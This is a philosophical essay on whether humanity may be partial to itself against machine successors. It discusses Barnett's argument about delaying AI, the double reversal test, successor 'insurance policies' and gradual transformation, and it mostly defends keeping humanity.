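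A related post argues that it is fine to be biased towards humans. In the discussion, one participant defended the bias by saying that any successors worth having could live alongside us. Another thought the bias was mainly useful for stopping us from handing the world to machines that turned out to feel nothing. In the successor case, coexistence is impossible and caution is unnecessary, so neither argument supports partiality there.

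The family analogy is harder to apply to eight billion strangers. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) argue that partiality must be based on a valuable relationship. You may save your drowning brother instead of two strangers, but not someone who merely shares your race or sex. They suggest that humans do have such a relationship, because we share the history in which our ancestors developed the abilities that make us persons. They present this only as a sketch, and note that Scheffler and the philosopher John Cottingham doubt that partiality to humanity makes sense if partiality depends on relationships.

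*Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (2016) uses Thomas Hurka's defence of partiality towards one's own country. Hurka thinks such partiality depends on what people have done together and how much good it produced. A man has no reason to be partial to an exact copy of his wife, because he shares no history with the copy. Former SS soldiers share a history, but it was evil, so it doesn't justify their loyalty to each other. Citizens who have never met can still have some reason for partiality if their country has produced something good, such as a national health service. People could have reason to be partial to humanity in the same way, since it has produced science and art, though also a great deal of cruelty.

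Hurka's example of the copied wife raises a problem for partiality towards the unborn. Future humans will resemble us but have done nothing with us yet, so they seem to be in the copy's position. Generations do overlap, and parents and children build a history together, but in the successor case the last humans have no children, so nobody loses a child they love. If inheriting our history is enough to justify partiality, successors trained on our books could inherit much of it too. Cottingham also mentions "planetism", partiality to creatures from one's own planet, which would include machines built on Earth.

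Pugh and colleagues also consider how strong partiality towards humans could be. They think that if we can save either a permanently unconscious human or a friendly extraterrestrial person from a fire, we must save the extraterrestrial, but that if both are persons, we may save the human. Partiality only breaks a tie in the second case, and they cite Jeff McMahan's view that it could justify doing only "marginally more" for our own species. If that means a weight of 1.05, the value of humanity's future rises to 105, which is still less than the value of the successors' future.

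The companion paper allows a stronger partiality when whole civilisations are at stake. If we could save either humanity or a more valuable alien civilisation, we might be permitted to save humanity, "at least up to a point". It also accepts that partiality may count for more when we decide which beings to create, because refusing to create someone doesn't harm them. This is the best support for partiality in the successor case, where everyone whose interests conflict is merely possible. But this support makes keeping humanity permissible, not required, and "up to a point" leaves open whether it is still permissible at 120.

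### Barnett on delaying AI

Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that many effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible and think of themselves as impartial, rely on a preference for humans when they argue for delaying AI. Their usual argument is that an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, whereas a delay would only postpone some of it, so even a small reduction in the risk from AI would justify a long delay.

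Barnett thinks this argument works for an asteroid that would end civilisation, but not for an AI takeover. If machines killed or disempowered us, they might build their own civilisation with as much happiness as ours. Someone who cares impartially about wellbeing would then need a reason to expect the machines' civilisation to be worse. Barnett accepts that there could be such reasons, for example that machines may not be conscious, but says advocates of delay seldom develop them. He concludes that the usual case for delay depends on valuing the human species for its own sake.

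Whether delay is worthwhile depends on which civilisation we expect to be better. Suppose humanity's future is worth 100, spread evenly over a billion years, and a ten-year delay reduces the chance of a machine takeover by one percentage point. The lost decade is worth 0.000001. If the machines' future would be worth 99, the lower chance of takeover raises expected value by 0.01, which is ten thousand times that loss. If it would be worth 101, the lower chance of takeover reduces expected value by 0.01 instead. Impartial people can therefore support delay if they expect the machines' future to be even slightly worse, but they need some grounds for expecting this.

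Several readers thought they had such grounds. One said that Barnett had given no evidence for a strong claim about the value of an AI civilisation. Barnett answered that we know too little to assume it would be better or worse. Others argued that machines probably won't share our values, whereas the next human generation will share most of them through its genes and upbringing. Barnett replied that people's values already differ, and that human data will shape the machines too. If the readers are right about the machines, they have a reason other than partiality to prefer a human future, though they are judging it by human values, which Williams would say is the only way to judge it.

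Other readers accepted the commitment Barnett had identified. One was happy to value human civilisation above an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. Another said that we have obligations to the generations before and after us, and so have no right to trade away our descendants' influence.

Barnett's argument can show that a conclusion doesn't follow from impartial premises, so its supporters need another premise, but it can't show that this premise is a bias. The premise might be partiality, conservatism about value or a duty to descendants, and each could be defensible. To establish status quo bias, a critic would have to show that the supporters would stop favouring humans if humans weren't already here; establishing prejudice would require showing that the preference has no good justification. Barnett doesn't claim that utilitarianism is better than other moral views, and admits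 to being partial to family, friends and many other people now alive.

That partiality makes Barnett more willing to accept some risk from AI, because people alive today could die as a result of a delay. Suppose a ten-year pause would halve a 2% risk of extinction. About 680 million people, or 8.3% of the population, would die of other causes in those ten years. If AI could have saved them all, which is a very generous assumption, the pause would lead to the deaths of far more people alive today than it saved. To break even, it would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points for each year it lasted. One critic expected a larger reduction than that, and also cared about future generations.

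Barnett compares people who value the species above its members to nationalists who care more about their nation's survival than about the people in it. This is a good challenge to the family analogy, since we usually love our relatives as individuals. Barnett supports it with a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive lives another hundred years in utopia and dies painlessly, and then conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and dies in pain, and new humans replace them. Barnett expects most people to choose the first, and they probably would. But choosing the second would mean a terrible sacrifice for everyone now alive, so rejecting it shows only that people's partiality to the species has limits. In the successor case, keeping humanity requires no such sacrifice, and even a fairly weak partiality might be enough to decide the choice.

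## Gradual transformation and the double reversal test

Someone who is partial to humans may not mind humans changing. Nina Panickssery wouldn't exchange humanity for something better, just as she wouldn't exchange her own family, but she accepts extremely gradual improvement if each generation grows out of the last and endorses the change. She compares this to our evolution from apes. She contrasts it with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas slowly become intelligent and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. A cleverer species ends up in charge in both cases, but the llamas don't descend from the chimps.

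This lets supporters of succession describe a series of small changes, each hard to refuse, instead of defending one large replacement. The double reversal test, a two-stage version of the reversal test, is a way to find such changes.

### The poisoned water

Bostrom and Ord imagine that a hazardous chemical has entered the water supply. Nobody can remove it, there is no other water source, and it will cause everyone mild brain damage. Scientists have just developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence enough to offset the damage. Surely people should take it.

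Many years later, the chemical is about to vanish, and people's brains will gradually recover. Because the therapy is permanent, everyone will become more intelligent than people were before the disaster. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to prevent this by pouring poison into the water or having brain surgery. But leaving the water alone has the same result as giving the therapy to a population that was never poisoned. They argue that if the first result is good, so is the second.

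The general test is for people who think that raising a parameter and lowering it would both have bad overall consequences. They first imagine that a natural factor threatens to move the parameter one way, and ask whether it would be good to offset this with an intervention. If so, they imagine that the natural factor is about to disappear, and ask whether it would be good to undo the intervention. If not, there is a strong *prima facie* case for intervening even if the natural factor had never appeared.

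The double reversal test uses a case in which two meanings of "status quo" conflict. The status quo can be the present level of something or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. Suppose intelligence starts at 100, the poison lowers it by 10 and the therapy raises it by 10. When the poison arrives, intelligence will fall to 90 unless people take the therapy to keep it at 100. When the poison later leaves, intelligence will rise to 110 unless people add more poison to keep it at 100. Someone attached to the present level would want the therapy and later the poison. Hardly anyone would want the poison, so the fact that 100 is the present level doesn't seem to be a good reason to stay there.

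Bostrom and Ord think people's judgment about the second stage already takes account of the four defences against the original test. If evolution had adapted us to our present intelligence, a rise to 110 would be harmful even if it came from cleaner water. Schools and laws would need the same adjustments, and any dangers of a more intelligent society would be the same. The test also deals with person-affecting views, because the people whose brains recover already exist. Anyone who rejects enhancement on these grounds should therefore want to keep the poison in the water.

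The test doesn't always favour change. If people were about to become shorter, we might have reason to give them growth hormone. If the cause of the shrinking then disappeared, we might have reason to stop the hormone, because extra height would be a nuisance with no obvious benefit. The test gives a different result for health. Suppose we slowed ageing to offset an environmental hazard that was shortening healthy life, and the environment then improved. Few people would start smoking heavily to avoid gaining extra healthy years.

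### Transition costs and the second stage

Bostrom and Ord look for a difference in consequences between enhancing people directly and letting the poison wear off. The poisoned population might find higher intelligence less unsettling because they had time to get used to the therapy, but Bostrom and Ord think this effect is unlikely to be large. In a footnote, they consider whether direct enhancement might set a precedent for further enhancement. A critic would have to show that such a precedent was much more likely than after the poisoning, and that further enhancement would be bad.

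The same footnote describes a repeated version of the test. In each of a series of disasters, a poison causes brain damage, people take a therapy to offset it, and they become more intelligent when the poison disappears. If each disaster eventually raises intelligence by 10, ten of them will raise it from 100 to 200. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should at any point refuse the therapy or keep the poison. If not, even a very large enhancement seems acceptable.

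In *Towards a Heuristic for Nanoethics* (2009), a chapter that Clarke cites, Christian Weidemann says he thinks the double reversal test is sometimes useful but can confuse the issue, because the practical question about many enhancements may be whether the benefits outweigh the transition costs.

The double reversal test can mislead us because people can be right not to undo a change that wasn't worth making. Suppose higher intelligence would bring benefits worth 10 but cause disruption with a harm of 12. Letting intelligence rise then has a value of −2. If poisoning the water to prevent the rise would do other harm worth 5, people should still refuse to do it, because −2 is better than −5. But a population with clean water can stay as it is, at 0, so enhancement would be a mistake for them.

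People might also refuse to add poison because of omission bias. We can deal with both problems by changing the second stage. Suppose the chemical leaks from a tank and will keep leaking at the same rate unless somebody closes a valve. People can now keep intelligence at 100 by doing nothing. If they would still close the valve, they must think higher intelligence is worth the disruption, and their judgment can't come from a reluctance to act. I think most people would close it, so Bostrom and Ord's example still works.

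The comparison leaves out the cost of the therapy, which people have already paid by the second stage but which a population that was never poisoned would still have to pay. This matters little in the original story, because Bostrom and Ord assume that the therapy is cheap and safe. It could matter much more if the intervention were a new population of machine minds, which might be expensive and dangerous to build.

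### Implants that stay in

Bostrom and Ord don't apply the double reversal test to replacing humanity. The two applications below are original analysis, and only the first gives the result a successionist might hope for.

Suppose a disease destroys a tenth of everyone's neurons, and surgeons fit implants that do the work of the missing cells. Years later the disease ends and the tissue grows back, leaving people with their whole original brain plus a tenth more capacity. Even if removing the implants were safe and painless, few people would want to lose the extra capacity. They would also have little reason to stop the tissue from growing back. So there is a case for offering such implants to healthy people, provided that the benefits justify the operation's risks and expense.

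The implants accumulate if the disease keeps returning. If the original brain counts as 100 units and each round adds 10 units of implants, people's minds are half machine after ten rounds and 90% machine after ninety. It never seems sensible to take the implants out.

This argument is about as good as the one about the water, because the people who receive the implants are the ones who benefit. But it supports adding machinery to human brains, not removing the human part. All 100 units of tissue are still there at the end, however many rounds there are. For people to become entirely artificial, the dead tissue would have to stay dead, so there would be no second stage. People might still be right to accept implants in that case, but only because an artificial part is better than a missing one.

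The difference matters if we are unsure whether machines can be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, discuss the thought experiment in which silicon chips replace a person's neurons one at a time. They think this replacement is conceptually possible but perhaps technically insurmountable, and they don't think we can learn much from it about whether we can build conscious machines. If chips can process information but can't feel, adding them to a healthy brain may not harm the person's experiences, but replacing the brain with them could gradually extinguish those experiences while the person kept behaving normally and reporting that all was well.

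If everyone's mind were 90% machine, no unaltered humans would be left, and the world might count as posthuman. Humanity would then have been replaced without anyone dying. But the people who gave up their human form would get the benefits themselves, whereas in the successor case the extra 20 goes to others. So someone could accept every implant and still reject the successors.

### Machine persons who stay on

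In the second application, births collapse and the human population falls from 100 million to 40 million. To keep farms and hospitals running, people build 60 million machine persons, who are conscious and have friends, plans and good lives. Births recover, and after some generations there are 100 million humans again. Should the humans delete the machine persons to bring the total population back to 100 million?

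Anyone who believes these machines are persons will be horrified by the suggestion to delete them. If we apply the double reversal test mechanically, their refusal to delete the machines is a strong reason to create machine persons even in a world where births never fell.

This doesn't follow. We refuse to delete the machine persons because they now exist and have a claim not to be killed. Before anyone built them, there was nobody to have such a claim. Suppose a couple have a second child because doctors expect their first to die, and the first then recovers. The couple must keep both children, but this doesn't show that every couple with one healthy child ought to have another.

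The poisoned water is different because it affects people who exist whatever we decide, and higher intelligence is good for them. Bostrom and Ord can therefore say that the second stage takes account of person-affecting views. They can't say this about an intervention that creates the people whose interests later count against undoing it.

A total utilitarian may answer that a good life adds the same amount of value whether or not the person already exists. On that view, the happiness of the 60 million machine persons is a reason to create them as well as to keep them. But a total utilitarian already believed this before hearing about the collapse in births. The double reversal test was meant to challenge people who don't believe it, and here it gives them no new reason to accept it.

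A fairer way to undo the intervention would be to stop building new machine persons once births have recovered, and let the existing ones live out their lives. This wouldn't kill anyone, and many of us would find it much less objectionable. Some people would want to keep building them, but they would probably be the same people who thought it was good to create machine persons in the first place.

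Even if the inference worked, it would support coexistence, not replacement. After one round there would be 100 million humans and 60 million machine persons. After ten rounds there would be 600 million machine persons, and only one person in seven would be human, but there would be as many humans as at the start. To eliminate the humans, someone would have to stop births from recovering, which corresponds to pouring poison into the water.

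If the Earth could support only 100 million persons of any kind, the returning humans and the machines would compete for room. People would have to decide whose numbers should shrink, and how, and the distinction between doing and allowing harm might then matter. They couldn't use the double reversal test to decide, because it relies on letting the natural recovery happen without undoing the earlier intervention, and there wouldn't be room for both the returning humans and the machines.

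### Successors as an insurance policy

The philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça have seriously proposed something like the first stage of this story. They think that humans collectively have intrinsic value and that we should protect humanity from extinction. But if an incurable virus or irreversible climate change made extinction likely, they would want successors to preserve some of what is valuable about us. The threat would have to develop slowly unless people had built the successors in advance, since a sudden nuclear war would leave no time to prepare.

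Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother who fears her sick daughter will die plans to replace her with a robot. Similarly, humanoid robots could study particular people and learn their voices, knowledge, tastes and affections. Robots would gradually replace some individuals, and other robots would help the last survivors find suitable copies of themselves. An algorithm would help choose which human traits to pass on, in order to make the successors less violent and more rational than we are.

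Lavazza and Vilaça admit that these robots would probably not be conscious in the way we are, and would therefore preserve only part of humanity's value, but they think this part could still be worth having. The robots might behave morally, even if they had no moral motives in the usual sense. They might also restart biological life from chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms into something like humans.

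In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler replies to this proposal and compares it to an insurance policy. One worry is that the proposal accepts extinction too quickly, when the same effort might be better spent on preventing it. This worry is especially serious if the threat is a superintelligent AI, because protecting the successors would presumably require a friendly AI strong enough to stop that threat, and such an AI should be able to save humanity as well. But Erler grants that we can't be sure of preventing every catastrophe and that it may be irresponsible to have no plan for the worst case.

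Erler's more serious doubt is whether the policy would produce a world of significant value. Its machines might be like AlphaZero, the game-playing program, and keep improving at science and the arts while nobody is conscious of any of it. Few of us would want to live extra years as a sleepwalker, writing a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. The proposal is much stronger if the successors are conscious, and Erler suggests reading it as a case for learning how to build conscious machines.

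Even then, we could accept the insurance policy and still keep humanity in the successor case. Suppose a human future would be worth 100, a future of conscious copies 60, and an empty world 0. If humanity is doomed, we should build the copies, but if the threat passes, the human future is still better. And if some humans survive to share the world with the copies, we would be in the same position as the people whose births recovered. We would have to treat the conscious copies decently, but we would have no reason to disappear in their favour.

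### Small steps and large changes

Successionists could leave out the disasters and argue directly from small steps. Replacing one neuron with a chip doesn't turn a human into something else, and neither does replacing another. If no single replacement does, a being with no neurons left seems to still be human.

This is sorites reasoning, named after the Greek word for a heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so repeating the step apparently shows that a single grain is a heap. Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong, but the conclusion is plainly false. The lack of a sharp boundary between humans and machines doesn't show that they don't differ, or that crossing from one to the other would be bad.

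A better argument is that if every step is an improvement, the whole series would seem to be one too. But it is hard to know that every step is an improvement. Suppose that each of a hundred operations improves a person's memory, which adds 0.2 units of value, but slightly dulls their feelings, which removes 0.3. They notice the better memory, but the change in feeling is too small to detect. Each operation seems to add 0.2 but really removes 0.1, so after all hundred the person is worse off by 10. We could make the same mistake in the repeated version of the double reversal test by judging each round separately. It would be sensible to compare the final state with the first one, and not only with the state just before it.

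Larry Temkin doubts that "better than" is transitive, meaning that it carries over from each step to the whole series. His doubt would apply even if we judged every step correctly. Nebel summarises one of his arguments, which compares very long lives of equal length. A life with two years of excruciating torture seems better than one with four years of slightly milder torture, which seems better than one with eight years of torture that is slightly milder again. If we keep doubling the time and reducing the pain, we eventually reach a life with nothing worse than an extra mosquito bite each month. After twenty doublings, the discomfort would last about two million years. If "better than" is transitive, the life with mosquito bites is worse than the one with two years of torture, but most people would judge it far better.

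If Temkin is right, each generation of increasingly artificial people could be better off than the last without the final generation being better off than we are. Many philosophers would rather reject one of the judgments about torture than give up transitivity, but Temkin's doubt about transitivity is another reason not to assume that a long series of improvements must end in something better.

Nebel's suggestion that we compare each option with the status quo is hard to follow during a gradual change, because the status quo keeps changing. People today might accept minds that are 10% machine but reject minds that are 90% machine. Once minds are 10% machine, that becomes the new status quo, and 20% may then seem acceptable. To stop before 90%, people would have to keep comparing each new proposal with the world they started from, which might by then seem quaint to them.

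Panickssery's condition that people endorse each step has a similar weakness. One of her readers reported changing so much in fifteen years that their younger self would have been horrified. The reader fought the changes for months but came to approve of them fully, and expected to approve of further changes that now seem horrifying. People's approval is some evidence that a change was good, but it is weaker evidence if the change altered the standards they use to judge it. For example, if an implant made people want more implants, they would endorse every step.

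The earlier self's horror isn't decisive either, since it may reflect status quo bias. Many seven-year-olds would be dismayed to learn that they will one day prefer conversation to toys, but that is no reason to stop them growing up.

### Who survives and what is lost

Whether a gradual change is good for people may depend on whether they survive it. According to one popular theory of personal identity, a person survives through psychological continuity. As Erler explains, this requires a strong enough chain of connections between a person's beliefs, desires, memories and other mental states at different times, but not an unbroken stream of consciousness, which humans don't have anyway. A woman of 90 may remember nothing of being 5, but she remembers being 60, when she could remember being 30, and so on back to 5.

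On this theory, someone could survive having their brain slowly rebuilt. Erler calls an extinction "benign" if humanity disappears but its members live on as posthumans, and "malignant" if they don't. If the relevant mental states can exist without consciousness, people might even survive as machines that feel nothing. Erler doubts the assumptions behind this and doubts that such a life would be worth much.

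The word "gradual" can be misleading here. In Lavazza and Vilaça's scenario, the population changes gradually, but each person is replaced by a separate robot that has learned to resemble them. The robot would hold a large store of the person's memories as stories, images, sounds and smells. Suppose a woman meets her finished copy on Tuesday and dies of the virus on Friday. The copy may comfort her family, but it is hard to believe that she has survived, because on Wednesday she and the copy were two different people. The successor case is gradual in the same way, since the last humans die one by one over many years and none of them becomes a successor.

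Panickssery cares about how change happens as well as where it ends. Some people have argued to her that if she accepts slow evolution, she should also accept a fast simulation of it, in which a computer runs the lives of her uploaded family and their descendants until the descendants emerge to repopulate the world. She replies that this might be fine if there were no errors and everyone in the simulation lived a life as real as ours. She adds that every generation would have to live in full, because she values her children for themselves and not just as a way of producing grandchildren. She is unsure whether she would edit her own genes one at a time until she became like one of her remote descendants, but thinks she might if she could reflect on each step. In practice, she thinks the risk of mistakes is too great to justify looking for a faster method than evolution.

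A conservative about value may find slow change easier to accept than replacement, but this depends on what they want to preserve. Latin turned into Italian while every generation could still talk to its children. If each generation replaced 2% of the remaining original vocabulary, about 30% would be left after sixty generations. Nobody destroyed Latin, and its speakers lost nothing they wanted to keep, but no community has spoken it as a first language for more than a thousand years. Someone who values a continuous tradition can be happy with this history, but someone who loves Latin itself, as a language people speak at home, has lost it as completely as if it had vanished overnight.

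The same is true of humanity. If we value a history of people who remember and learn from those before them, a slow transformation could preserve it. But if we value human bodies and the kinds of life that go with them, small steps could eventually destroy them, and a conservative who refuses even small destructive steps would have to resist early. Slow change gives people time to notice a loss and turn back, though it also makes the loss harder to notice.

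Torres distinguishes AI successionists from people who hope to become posthuman themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. These people do want this kind of continuity. Torres gives the example of Sam Altman, who has said that we must merge with machines to survive and has signed up with a company that hopes to digitise his brain. If such people would survive the change, the case for it is stronger than the case for building separate beings, because those who give up being human would get something in return.

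This doesn't help people who prefer to stay as they are. Torres's prediction that posthumans wouldn't keep them around may be wrong, since we keep nature reserves on land we could farm. But if 99% of people chose to transform themselves and 1% did not, the 99%'s continuity with their former selves would not give them the right to replace the 1%.
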